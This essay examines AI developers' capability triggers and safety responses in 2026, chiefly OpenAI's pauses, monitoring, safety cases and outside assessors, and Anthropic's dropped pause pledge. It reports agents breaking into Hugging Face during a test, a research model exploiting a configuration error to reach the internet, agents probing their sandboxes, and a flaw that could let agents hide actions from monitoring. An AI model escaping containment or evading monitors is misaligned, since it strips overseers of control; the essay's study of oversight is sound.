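AI developers have published triggers of this kind for several years. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, including High and the more serious Critical, and links them to safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. At the beginning of September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. If OpenAI had waited until it treated a model as High to start building safeguards for the Critical level, any that took more than seven months to build would have been late.

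One part of the system, the safety margin, worked as intended. On 7 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability and paused some of its work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI thus acted on a reasonable doubt instead of waiting for proof.

Much of the response was improvised, though. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring and security because of that incident and the early evidence about Astra. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after a model had already come close to the highest level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new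 monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed. A developer can plan for that increase much more easily before it has a powerful model waiting.

The next pause followed an incident rather than a test score. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use.

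The pause gave OpenAI time to find and repair weaknesses, but outsiders could not confirm that it had repaired them all. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

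OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By November it had made some of its emergency measures routine. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

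OpenAI cut off internet access during training less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. If it had started this work in February, when it first treated a model as High, it could probably have finished before July. This is partly hindsight, because OpenAI learned from the break-in not to rely on isolated test environments alone. But a planned exercise in which agents try to escape could have revealed some of the same weaknesses earlier and with less harm.

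Outside checks took longer to arrange. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

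### Triggers that developers will act on

A trigger is useful only if the organisation will carry out the planned response. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards became inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a company pauses alone, its rivals catch up and any danger from their models remains. The pledge was most likely to fail in a close race, which is also when developers have the least time for safety work.

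Later in the year, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic therefore still delayed training voluntarily after dropping the pledge, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when it will do so again or for how long.

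OpenAI draws a similar conclusion about competition from its own pause in September. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building a model above each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so partly because the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. With common standards, a cautious company would no longer fall behind by stopping. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

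The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models reliably. To set this threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so it could barely change during a jump like the one that reasoning models brought in 2024, and planners would need other tests to detect it.
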